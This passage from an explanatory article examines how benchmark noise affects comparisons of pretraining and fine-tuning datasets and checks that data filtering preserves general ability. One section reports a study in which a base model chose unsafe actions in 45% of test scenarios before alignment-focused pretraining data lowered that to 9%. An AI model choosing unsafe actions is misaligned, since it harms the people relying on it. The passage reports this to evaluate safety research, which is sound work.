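Another approach is to remove the parts of a test that contribute mostly noise. Heineman and colleagues computed the signal-to-noise ratio of each MMLU subject and added subjects one at a time, starting with the highest. The best 16 of the 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, or about eight of the 300 pairs. But Heineman and colleagues don't describe testing these 16 subjects on new datasets. Choosing the subjects with the highest ratios tends to improve results on the models used to choose them, even if the subjects differ only by chance.

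They also looked at the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions were flawed according to MMLU-Redux. Ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, and ten or more would occur about 8% of the time. Flawed questions may well make a subject noisier, but this overlap is only weak evidence that they do. A team that keeps only 16 subjects could also miss a dataset's effect on the other 41.

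Madaan and colleagues tried to choose individual items with a method from educational testing. An item's discrimination is the correlation between getting that item right and getting a high overall score. They calculated this for each item using 56 models, removed up to 20% of the items, starting with the lowest values, and tested the result on the 14 strongest models, which they had held out.

The standard error fell slightly and scores rose a little more steadily during training, but the shorter tests also gave different average scores from the full ones. The main difficulty was that items that separated weak models often did not separate strong ones. Some items that every weaker model missed were informative only for the strongest models, so removing them would have made the test worse for later models. Splitting the models at random also helped little or not at all.

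Madaan and colleagues also tested 100-item subsets of each benchmark, which other researchers had selected to reproduce the full score with less computation. With these subsets, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points on HellaSwag and from 0.80 to 1.80 on ARC-Challenge. The HellaSwag figure is close to what a random sample would give, since using a hundredth of the items should make independent noise about ten times larger. Such subsets can estimate a model's general level, but they are poorly suited to comparing two datasets.

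Adding more items doesn't always solve the problem. Heineman and colleagues found that 1,000 ARC-Easy questions led to better decisions between datasets than all of MMLU, which has 14 times as many questions. Some benchmarks improved little beyond about 1,000 items. Extra items reduce the noise from individual items, but they can't create a difference between two equally good datasets or remove changes that affect the whole test.

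*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report, describes how Ai2 applied these findings when evaluating its model. The team calculated signal-to-noise ratios from the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and from ten other models trained with similar amounts of compute. It then replaced samples of 1,000 items with full test sets where possible. It also dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between favouring "yes" and favouring "no". It kept the code-reasoning test CRUXEval because no other test measured the same skill, but reported it separately so that its noise wouldn't affect the average.

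### How much a wrong ranking costs

Decision accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, whether the two datasets are 0.1 or 5 points apart. In the example with datasets A, B and C, the small models' scores put B above A, and the team lost two points by choosing B. If the scores had reversed B and C instead, decision accuracy would still have been 67%, but the team would have chosen A and lost nothing.

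*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) examines this problem for many kinds of evaluation, including DataDecide. A ranking of 25 datasets could put the worst one first and leave the rest in perfect order, and its decision accuracy would still be 92%, because only 24 of the 300 pairs would be wrong. By the same reasoning, a team with the 95.3% decision accuracy on HellaSwag could choose the 15th-best dataset. Viola calculated that none of DataDecide's ten model sizes up to 150 million parameters had high enough decision accuracy to guarantee choosing a dataset whose average score was within one point of the best.

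These are worst cases, and real mistakes are usually smaller. Noise most often swaps datasets with similar scores, so picking the wrong dataset in many of HellaSwag's 77 misranked pairs may lower the score very little. For a team that wants one good dataset, the more useful figure is how many points lower a large model scores when trained on the team's choice instead of the best alternative. Researchers can calculate this from DataDecide because it includes large models trained on all 25 datasets, but a team that trains a large model only on its chosen dataset can't.

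## Experiments that compare ways of selecting fine-tuning data

In the pretraining experiments, each model learned only from its own dataset. Fine-tuning experiments start with copies of one base model and often train each copy for only a few dozen steps, on a subset of instructions selected by a different method.

### One published table

Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, chose 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, about 2,600 examples, in seven ways. One subset was random and another held the longest responses. Two methods, DEITA and DS², combined quality ratings that came directly or indirectly from OpenAI's models with a preference for varied examples. The fifth method, IFD (instruction-following difficulty), measures how much an instruction x helps a small model predict the response y:

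IFD(x, y) = PPL(y | x) / PPL(y)

PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A ratio near 1 means the instruction hardly helps, which the method takes as a sign of a difficult and therefore useful example. It discards examples with ratios of 1 or more and keeps those with the highest ratios among the rest.

T-SHIRT, the paper's own method, refines this score. It counts only the 50% or 75% of response tokens whose probability the instruction changes most. It then recomputes each example's score 30 times with small random changes to its embedding, keeps twice as many high-scoring examples as it needs, and selects the half whose scores vary least.

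The table below shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B in percent. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and BBH tests multi-step reasoning. The last column is recalculated from the published scores.

| Training data | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | BBH | Average | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 79.54 | 72.19 | 61.69 | 77.10 | 58.37 | 50.82 | 66.62 | 64.52 |
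| Random | 81.97 | 74.27 | 64.68 | 33.13 | 59.06 | 53.34 | 61.08 | 66.66 |
| Longest | 82.47 | 73.92 | 65.61 | 84.61 | 61.48 | 53.52 | 70.27 | 67.40 |
| DEITA | 81.94 | 74.15 | 65.02 | 82.79 | 58.77 | 52.65 | 69.22 | 66.51 |
| DS² | 82.07 | 74.35 | 65.10 | 82.11 | 60.58 | 54.11 | 69.72 | 67.24 |
| IFD | 82.66 | 74.33 | 64.76 | 86.50 | 60.86 | 53.76 | 70.48 | 67.27 |
| T-SHIRT (50%) | 82.39 | 74.23 | 66.21 | 86.81 | 61.58 | 54.21 | 70.91 | 67.72 |
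| T-SHIRT (75%) | 82.45 | 74.06 | 65.78 | 87.19 | 61.12 | 54.14 | 70.79 | 67.51 |

Across the seven subsets, scores differ by at most 0.72 points on HellaSwag, 0.43 on MMLU and 1.53 on ARC-Challenge. The thresholds for a paired comparison were about 0.5, 0.5 and 1.6 points, so only the HellaSwag range exceeds its threshold. But those thresholds are for two models picked in advance, and the best and worst of seven will differ by more. With the same assumed disagreement rates, seven equally good copies would show these ranges:

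| Benchmark | Observed range | Average range if all seven are equal | Range exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.53 | 1.58 | 2.44 |

The differences between selection methods on MMLU and ARC-Challenge look just like chance variation, and those on HellaSwag are borderline. DS² scores highest on MMLU, IFD on HellaSwag and T-SHIRT on ARC-Challenge. The random subset comes third on MMLU.

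### An average that depends on one test

On the six-test average, T-SHIRT (50%) beats the random subset by 9.83 points. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accounts for 91% of this lead. On the other five tests, T-SHIRT leads by 1.06 points on average, and nearly half of that comes from TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions.

GSM8K also changes the order of the other rows. The full dataset beats the random subset by 5.5 points when GSM8K is included, but without it the random subset leads by 2.1 points and also moves ahead of DEITA.

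The model fine-tuned on the random subset scores 33.13% on GSM8K, and its answer format is a more likely cause than a loss of mathematical ability. That model does about as well as the others on MMLU and BBH, and fine-tuning on the full dataset, which contains every example in the random subset, gives 77.10% on GSM8K. On this benchmark, the model writes out a solution and a program looks for an exact match with the answer, so a correct solution with an unexpected ending can score zero.

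Format may not explain all the GSM8K gaps. Llama-3.1-8B, the other base model in the study, scored close to 32% when fine-tuned on either the random subset or the full dataset, but 51.25% when fine-tuned on the longest responses. Long responses often contain worked steps, and a model that learns to write out its steps may really solve more problems.

Fu and colleagues do not explain the random subset's score. They report one result per model, with no repeats or error bars, so the score could also come from a bad run, like the one that lowered the Greek reasoning model's score by more than seven points. Reading a few dozen of the wrong answers would probably show whether format was the cause.

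Small differences in average scores can also be misleading. More than half of T-SHIRT's 0.43-point average lead over IFD on Qwen comes from ARC-Challenge, where T-SHIRT answered 17 more questions correctly.

### Larger gaps on Llama

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are quite different:

| Training data | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 55.97 | 77.89 | 59.77 |
| Random 5% | 57.94 | 81.29 | 61.37 |
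| Six other 5% subsets | 58.45–61.95 | 81.92–83.14 | 61.83–64.11 |

On HellaSwag, fine-tuning on the full dataset gives scores 3.4 to 5.3 points lower than fine-tuning on the subsets. These gaps are well above the 1.1-point threshold that applies even if two models make their mistakes independently.

In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) found a similar gap with 10% subsets of the same dataset. Mistral-7B scored 73.0% on HellaSwag after training on the full dataset and 78.4% to 81.1% after training on the subsets. They take such results as a sign that the full dataset is redundant and noisy.

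Noisy data is a doubtful explanation, because the random subset in the Llama table has about the same share of bad examples as the full dataset and still scores 3.4 points higher. The amount of training also differs. In the T-SHIRT study, three passes take about 1,200 training steps on the full dataset but about 60 on a 5% subset, so the full-data model may have moved further from the base model. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the number of steps, so a subset of 1,024 examples gets 16 passes and one of 8,192 gets two.

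The comparison between subsets of equal size is more informative about selection. The random subset scores lowest on all three tests, and the best subset leads it by 4.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.9 on HellaSwag and 2.7 on MMLU. If seven models were equally good, a gap this large between the highest and lowest scores would occur by chance less than 5% of the time on each test. The ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag gaps also exceed the thresholds for seed variation derived from repeated pretraining runs. There was only one random subset, and it may have been an unlucky draw. Even so, these results are fairly good evidence that the benchmarks can distinguish between fine-tuning datasets when the effects are large enough.

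The table has no row for the base model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the best subsets improved Llama or only harmed it less than the other subsets did. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field for often leaving out this baseline. In some of its experiments, even the strongest selection methods did not improve on the base model.

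### Do selection methods beat random subsets?

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) compared four methods of selecting fine-tuning data with random selection in over 60 configurations. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four instruction datasets, using three random subsets for each comparison. No method beat random selection consistently across all the evaluations.

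DEITA was the only method that always beat random selection on AlpacaEval, where a stronger language model judges which of two responses is better. On Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 instructions written by people, a method called Cherry came first with 5,000 examples and last with 10,000. Some reversals like this may be noise, because Diddee and Ippolito used only 300 AlpacaEval prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points.

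Whether data selection methods appeared to beat random selection also depended on the choice of benchmarks. Random selection was the worst method for every dataset on MMLU alone, but it was competitive on a wider average that included ARC and HellaSwag, especially with larger subsets.

The MMLU differences between the selection methods were small. Diddee and Ippolito report scores for 12 combinations of dataset and method with 1,000 examples, each under three training set-ups, and all 36 scores lie between 34.3% and 35.4%. Halving the learning rate reduced the range across the 12 combinations from 1.0 to 0.5 points, so the choice of learning rate can affect how different the datasets appear.

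One of their results suggests that the selection methods do recognise useful examples. They drew additional random subsets from only the examples that none of the methods had rated highly, and these subsets did worse than everything else in most evaluations. But an ordinary random subset contains enough useful examples to perform about as well as a selected one.

Selecting fine-tuning data can cost more than training on all of it. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that choosing examples from the 52,000 in Alpaca costs about $111 with Cherry and $34 with DEITA, while fine-tuning on the whole dataset costs $16.

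*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested five methods that prefer difficult examples on three multiple-choice datasets where fine-tuning raises accuracy by at least ten points. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Pandia et al. suggest that this is because a random subset covers all of the data, while difficult examples come from a narrow part of it.

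Coverage was measured by grouping the training examples into clusters and comparing how the full dataset and each subset were spread across them. Models trained on subsets that differed more from the full dataset tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. These correlations probably overstate the role of coverage, because they combine subsets of very different sizes. Larger subsets resemble the full dataset more closely and also provide more training.

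They ran a stronger test on Tülu 3, a varied collection that they reduced to 50,000 examples. Their coverage method groups the collection into 50,000 clusters and takes one example from each. The table compares OLMo 2 7B's scores, in percent, under this method and random selection on MMLU and on HumanEval, a test of writing Python code.

| Share of data | MMLU, random | MMLU, coverage | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, coverage |
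|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9 | 61.6 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 61.2 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 61.6 | 62.7 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| 15% | 61.9 | 62.1 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 25% | 61.7 | 62.6 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| 100% | 62.2 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Coverage scores higher on MMLU at all five sizes, and four of the five gaps exceed the half-point paired threshold. The consistency across sizes is more convincing than any single gap. On HumanEval, coverage scores lower at the two smallest sizes and higher at the other three.

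Another suspicious score in the same experiment is the 7.5% on BBH from a method that prefers examples whose probability varies during training. That score came from 500 examples, and the method reached 49.7% with 2,500. Reasoning ability is unlikely to improve that much from 2,000 more examples. BBH requires an exact match, so the model trained on 500 examples may not have learned the expected answer format.

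### Selection from millions of examples

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected data from pools of up to 5.8 million examples of mixed quality. Their best method, RDS+, represents sample questions from the target tests and each candidate example by a weighted average of the base model's internal activations. It then cycles through the questions, picking the most similar candidate for each.

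The table gives the lowest and highest scores across methods, in percent. The first three rows are for Llama 2 7B and the last is for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Examples selected | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from 200,000 | 42.6–47.1 | 4.3–45.9 |
| 10,000 from 5.8 million | 41.9–47.5 | 2.5–53.5 |
| 326,000 from 5.8 million | 45.7–53.1 | 5.6–59.4 |
| 939,000 from the Tülu 3 pool | 57.0–62.5 | 71.9–84.5 |

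In the last experiment, four of the five models score between 61.6% and 62.5% on MMLU, while their AlpacaEval scores range from 71.9% to 80.2%. The fifth model, which was trained on data that resembled chat questions instead of the tests, scores 57.0% on MMLU. In the other experiments, the highest and lowest MMLU scores differ by 4.5 to 7.4 points, which is far above sampling error, so MMLU scores do change when the datasets differ enough.

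Datasets rank differently on MMLU than on the wider average. Selecting 326,000 examples with RDS+ gave the best average over seven tests, 50.9%, compared with 47.5% for a random subset balanced across sources. On MMLU, RDS+ scored 50.2%, below the balanced random subset (51.5%) and an unbalanced one (52.2%). Choosing examples of medium perplexity gave the highest MMLU score, 53.1%, but a seven-test average of only 41.3%.

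GSM8K again accounts for a large share of RDS+'s lead over the balanced random subset (57%). The cause is easier to identify here because RDS+ searched for data similar to sample GSM8K questions and selected more examples with worked reasoning. The gain is real for a team that wants those skills, but it doesn't show that RDS+ finds better data for every purpose.

AlpacaEval scores vary widely, but that doesn't make it the better test. In the 326,000-example experiment, data chosen by IFD scored 57.4% on AlpacaEval but only 17.0% on SQuAD, a reading test where most methods scored above 80%. Ivison and colleagues note that training on responses from GPT models raises AlpacaEval scores, so part of the variation may reflect style.

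The random baselines are averages of three runs, each with a new subset, but the other methods were run once each. That is a reasonable compromise at this scale. RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every subset size tested.

### Small but consistent margins in 2026

Han and Huang select examples by how much each one helps a model with related instructions when placed in the prompt as a demonstration. They tested two base models and two datasets on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, which gives 12 results. Their method scored highest of five selection methods in 11 of them. Its margins over the runner-up were mostly below the paired thresholds, and one margin on MMLU was 0.08 points, or about 11 questions.

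The 11 wins out of 12 are stronger evidence than any of those margins, but they come from only four fine-tuned models, and the main comparison has no random baseline. The ranking of the other methods also depends on the set-up. With Llama-3.1-8B and Alpaca-GPT4, Han and Huang's DEITA subset beat their IFD subset by 4.7 points on ARC-Challenge, whereas in the T-SHIRT table IFD beat DEITA by 1.6 points. One study used 10% of the data and the other 5%, and they also used different test settings.

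Han and Huang included a random baseline in a medical experiment, with 30% of the data in each subset. On medical questions from MMLU, Llama scored 65.3% when fine-tuned on their subset and 45.7% when fine-tuned on a random one. On MedQA, another medical test, the model trained on the random subset scored 29.5%, while the one trained on the full dataset scored 44.2%. These gaps are far too large to be explained by sampling error, but without repeated runs or a base-model score, they could reflect one failed training run.

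*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, which reports averages over five seeds, gives stronger evidence on this point. Its method had the highest average score in all six combinations of three data pools and two base models, ahead of random selection and seven other methods. The comparison used the other methods' default settings, which may not have suited the new pools.

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports three independent searches for a good subset of fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They scored 42.23, 42.28 and 41.69, compared with 40.54 for the strongest competing method, so one lucky search probably doesn't explain the gain. But each search could fully evaluate up to 15 candidates. If it chose the winner by the reported score, it had more chances to get a high score by luck than methods with only one attempt.

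### Why the gaps are often small

The methods may be equally good. This is plausible for a fairly uniform dataset such as Alpaca-GPT4, where GPT-4 wrote every response and even a random 5% is decent training data. It can't be true in general, because Ivison and colleagues found large differences between methods when selecting from mixed pools.

The benchmarks may also fail to measure what fine-tuning changes. In the Tülu 3 experiment, training on all 50,000 examples instead of a random 500 raised MMLU by 1.3 points and HumanEval by 15.1, so MMLU is a poor measure of what the extra examples taught. The Llama results show that such tests can still detect differences between subsets, so a small gap doesn't always mean the benchmark is insensitive.

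A third explanation is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, proposed in the 2023 paper LIMA. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that instruction tuning mostly teaches it how to respond. Fu and colleagues recount that a 65-billion-parameter model did well after fine-tuning on only 1,000 hand-picked examples. If the hypothesis is right, no choice of 2,600 ordinary instructions should add much to a model's knowledge of school science or law. Selection could still affect the model's style, its answer format and how much knowledge it loses.

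Haupt and colleagues seem to contradict this. They estimated what it would cost to improve individual benchmark items by pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers). Using a set of 4-billion-parameter models that differed in the amount of each kind of training, they fitted a straight line for every item:

probability of the correct answer = α + β × amount of training

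Dividing the price of one unit of training by β gives the cost of improvement. Fine-tuning was the cheapest option for 50.3% of items, reinforcement learning for 35.4% and pretraining for 14.3%.

However, even the cheapest option can have a tiny effect per example. Improving a model's result by 10% on one HellaSwag item, about tricks with trained dogs, would take an estimated $385 of fine-tuning, or about 1.9 million examples at the study's price of $0.0002 each. A subset of 2,600 examples would cost 52 cents and barely change the result. This calculation assumes that every example has the same effect, but early examples may have more, since the reference model had already learned from 100,000. The estimates for single items are also very uncertain. This item ranks about 1,490th of some 14,900 by cost, with a 95% interval from 194th to 13,373rd.

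The study is therefore consistent with a weaker form of LIMA's hypothesis, that fine-tuning can improve benchmark answers but small instruction datasets add little knowledge. Some of the improvement may come from practice with answer letters. The gaps on Qwen seem most likely to be small because the training datasets are similar and add little new knowledge. Sampling error also seems large enough to hide any remaining differences.

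### Log-loss as an alternative measure

Some researchers compare fine-tuned models by log-loss, the average negative log-probability per token of a reference response. It is a continuous score, like bits per byte. Jain and colleagues use it both to select data and to evaluate the resulting model.

Their method relies on a symmetry. Let ℓ(θ, z) be the loss of a model with weights θ on a target example z, and let θₓ be the weights after one small training step of size η on a candidate example x. Then

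ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θₓ, z) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(θ, z), ∇ℓ(θ, x)⟩

The right-hand side multiplies the two examples' gradients, the directions in which training on each would change the weights, and it stays the same if x and z are swapped. One can therefore train briefly on the target examples and check which candidates' losses change, instead of training on each candidate and checking the target examples.

With Llama 3 8B, this selection gave a lower loss than random subsets in most settings, averaged over ten runs, each with fresh samples and 10,000 test examples. In some cases the improvement was as large as that from doubling the number of training examples. The gain was small when the pool and the target came from the same dataset, where a random subset should already do well. Jain and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for random selection, which somewhat favored the random subsets in the comparison.

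As with bits per byte, a lower loss does not necessarily mean more correct answers. Nayak and colleagues compared 500-example subsets on five tasks, including MMLU-Pro. LESS, a gradient-based method, gave the lowest loss on all five, but a subset chosen with an ordinary text-embedding model performed better on four of them, despite a much higher loss. Nayak and colleagues measured the loss on the same sample questions that had guided the selection, which may have favored LESS. Jain and colleagues used separate test examples, but their main experiments include no multiple-choice benchmark, so it is unknown whether their lower losses would lead to higher scores on HellaSwag or MMLU.

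## Claims that data curation does no harm to general ability

Developers sometimes change training data for reasons unrelated to benchmark scores, for example to remove text about biological weapons or to add stories in which AI systems behave well. They then run tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA to check that the model has kept its general ability. They hope to find only a small gap, so a poor test works in their favour. A real loss won't be statistically significant if the test is too noisy, and it won't show up in the scores at all if the questions have nothing to do with what the training data changed.

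### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A significance test on a benchmark with few questions may miss even a large loss of ability. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which is about making a trained model forget specific facts, compares an existing method with an extended version of it. All the differences on general tests are within 1.2 standard errors, so the paper describes general capability as "preserved". On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, the score drops by 3.7 points, and the paper's figures imply a 95% interval of about −14 to +7 points for the difference. On MMLU, the interval is about −0.8 to +1.4. Neither difference is significant, but only the MMLU result rules out a serious loss.

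Most published comparisons of compressed models are similarly inconclusive. Singh examined 1,398 comparisons, mostly of older compression methods. He found a significant difference in 26.5% of them, but only 4.9% were precise enough to show that accuracy had stayed within 2 points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with an advance statement of how large a difference would count as negligible.

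### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The European Medicines Agency recommends a procedure that also works for language models:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a tolerance, the largest loss that would be acceptable. (Statisticians call it the non-inferiority margin.)
2. Test both models on the same items and calculate the change in accuracy with its 95% confidence interval, which is the change ± 1.96 paired standard errors.
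3. Conclude that there is no unacceptable loss only if the whole interval lies above minus the tolerance.

As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the starting assumption is now that the new model is unacceptably worse, and researchers need enough evidence to reject that assumption. Such evidence is harder to get from a small test.

Suppose a model loses 0.4 points after its training data is filtered, and the tolerance is 1 point. The table uses the disagreement rates assumed earlier for fine-tuned copies of one base model.

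| Benchmark | Assumed disagreement | 95% interval for the change | Rules out a 1-point loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6% | −0.9 to +0.1 | Yes |
| MMLU | 8% | −0.9 to +0.1 | Yes |
| ARC-Easy | 6% | −1.4 to +0.6 | No |
| PIQA | 6% | −1.5 to +0.7 | No |
| ARC-Challenge | 8% | −2.0 to +1.2 | No |

None of the five drops is statistically significant, but only HellaSwag and MMLU pass. On ARC-Challenge, even a tie would fail because the interval would extend to −1.6. The filtered model would have to score at least 0.6 points higher than the original to pass. A drop of 0.5 points on HellaSwag, with an interval of −0.98 to −0.02, would be statistically significant but would still pass because the whole interval is within the one-point tolerance.

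These intervals cover question sampling only, and would be wider if they also allowed for variation between training runs.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a tolerance of 2 points because its 2,000-item tests can't resolve smaller differences. That is a sensible limit on what to claim, but a 2-point loss, about 280 questions on MMLU, could still matter. A stricter tolerance requires many more test items. Singh estimates that, for a typical compressed model, it takes 2,164 items to show that MMLU accuracy has stayed within 2 points, and 8,656 to show that it has stayed within 1. Small losses can also accumulate. A developer who applies five filters in turn and compares each new model only with the previous one could lose almost 5 points without ever exceeding a 1-point tolerance.

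### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering training data is effective against some undesired capabilities, but it is costly, makes errors and can lower the quality of the dataset. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on knowledge related to biological threats. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific text and practice questions. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or 8% to 9% of all documents. Their mild filter passed those documents to a classifier and removed only the ones it flagged.

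The table shows accuracy in percent. WMDP-Bio measures knowledge of hazardous biology, so a lower score is better, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 55.75 | 47.08 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.37 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 55.90 | 47.29 |
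| Strict | Mild | 33.99 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 55.78 | 54.05 |
| Mild | Mild | 35.25 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 55.41 | 51.81 |
| Mild | Strict | 36.75 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 55.67 | 48.86 |

Each row of the table is a single training run. The paper reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", but the table supports this better for some filters than for others. Wang's rule for models trained from scratch gives 95% intervals of about ±0.8 points on MMLU, ±1.0 on HellaSwag and ±1.9 on PIQA. The model with the strict filter followed by the mild one therefore passes a 1-point tolerance on MMLU and HellaSwag but not on PIQA.

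The two models with the strict filter in the final stage lost 1.7 and 1.8 points on MMLU, which is more than question sampling can explain. One run could lose that much by chance, but two similar losses make chance a less likely explanation. Some of the loss may be in biology, where a drop would be expected. But the four MMLU subjects that O'Brien and colleagues set aside as biology contain only about 5% of the questions, so accuracy there would have to fall by about 33 points to account for the whole loss. Accuracy may also have fallen in other medical subjects.

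Averaging the four general tests hides this loss. In the last row, the average is 0.2 points higher than the unfiltered model's, because gains on LAMBADA and PIQA outweigh the drop on MMLU. LAMBADA scores rose by as much as 7 points, though there is no obvious reason why removing biology papers would make a model better at finishing stories. Something else probably differed between the runs, perhaps the documents that replaced the filtered ones. If unrelated differences can raise a score that much, they could also hide a loss caused by filtering.

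### Checking close to what was removed

Filtering is most likely to damage ability in subjects close to the filtered material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they tested harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU as well as all of MMLU, mathematics, prose and code. Accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They found no significant drop on the harmless tests at the filter setting they chose, but they did not say how large a drop they would accept.

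The scale also makes losses on the harmless tests look smaller, because it measures how much of a model's lead over random guessing remains after filtering. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance on WMDP, so losing 2.9 points counts as a 33% reduction. For a model that scored 65% on MMLU, which is 40 points above chance, the same loss would count as only 7%.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on the MMLU subjects they wanted to preserve, including biology. They also measured how well smaller models predicted the text of biology papers. This continuous measure did show side effects, and removing whole documents harmed biology more than removing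 individual tokens for the same reduction in medical knowledge. The smaller models were too weak to give a clear signal on multiple-choice tests.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether training a model on stories and articles about AI systems affects how it behaves. They added synthetic documents in which AI systems make safe choices, and these made up about 1% of the training text. In test scenarios, their 6.9-billion-parameter base model then chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, down from 45%.

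Seven tests measured general ability after further training had turned the base models into assistants. The table gives three of the scores and the overall average, in percent.

| Change to the training data | MMLU | ARC-Easy | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 85 | 66 | 49 |
| Text about AI removed | 53 | 83 | 65 | 48 |
| Positive documents throughout | 51 | 74 | 55 | 45 |
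| Positive documents in the last 50 billion tokens | 47 | 83 | 58 | 47 |
| Positive documents in a short extra stage | 47 | 83 | 63 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues conclude that the method has a "minimal safety tax", since the average falls by only 2 to 4 points. But when the documents were present throughout, ARC-Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points. Both drops are larger than sampling error would explain, since the 95% intervals would be only about ±2 points on ARC-Easy and ±3 on PIQA even if the two models made their mistakes independently. On PIQA, the model's lead over chance shrank from 16 points to 5. They describe MMLU as largely consistent, although two of the three models lost 6 points on it. The average fell less partly because it includes tests that barely changed, such as one of obscure facts on which every model scored 10% or 11%.

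The table is therefore evidence of harm, though the cause is uncertain. Each model was trained only once, which took about 20,000 H100 GPU hours. The losses are far larger than the seed noise in Madaan and colleagues' pretraining runs, but if the assistants wrote out their answers, format errors could explain some of the losses. Tice and colleagues also point out that the developers of their web dataset had tuned it on MMLU, ARC-Easy and PIQA, so adding almost any other text might lower those scores. Training a model with 1% unrelated synthetic text would help test this.

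They also ran these tests to rule out differences in ability as the explanation for the safer choices, and the results serve that narrower purpose better. A model that still scores 74% on ARC-Easy can probably understand a scenario with two options, and a general loss of ability would be more likely to push its choices towards 50% than down to 9%.

### What four multiple-choice tests leave unmeasured

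In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, researchers trained models on survey answers that represented different political, educational and religious groups. They trained 11 versions of each model, raising the share of one group's opinions from 0% to 100%. The table shows average percentage scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The last row is for models that learned to reason before answering and went through two further stages of training.

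| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.8 | 54.9 | 82.0 | 81.1 | 49.7 |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 61.7 | 54.3 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 39.8 |
| Trained in three stages to reason first | 52.5 | 57.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 49.2 |

The paper finds that the mix of opinions had no systematic effect on general ability, and the small variation among the 11 versions supports this. It acknowledges that the training itself did have an effect. Checking only ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and PIQA would have shown changes of about 2 points or less, and missed a 10-point loss in mathematics after direct fine-tuning.

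The 14-point drop on MMLU in the last row may not be a loss of knowledge, because scores rose on ARC-Challenge, which also tests school subjects. The drop may instead come from the answer format, since MMLU normally requires an answer letter straight away and these models had learned to reason first. A benchmark score can therefore fall without any loss of ability, as well as fail to reveal a real one.

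All four benchmarks ask a model to choose among a few short answers in English. They don't require it to write a program, work through a long document, follow several instructions at once or answer in another language. Research on compression shows that such abilities can decline separately. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested models on the same questions before and after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. After aggressive pruning, many models could still pick an answer from a list but could no longer produce it themselves. In one case, English performance barely fell while written answers in Swahili became much worse. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that broad knowledge survived compression better than role-specific knowledge or the ability to maintain a consistent persona. Filtering data may not cause the same losses, but these four benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting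 them.

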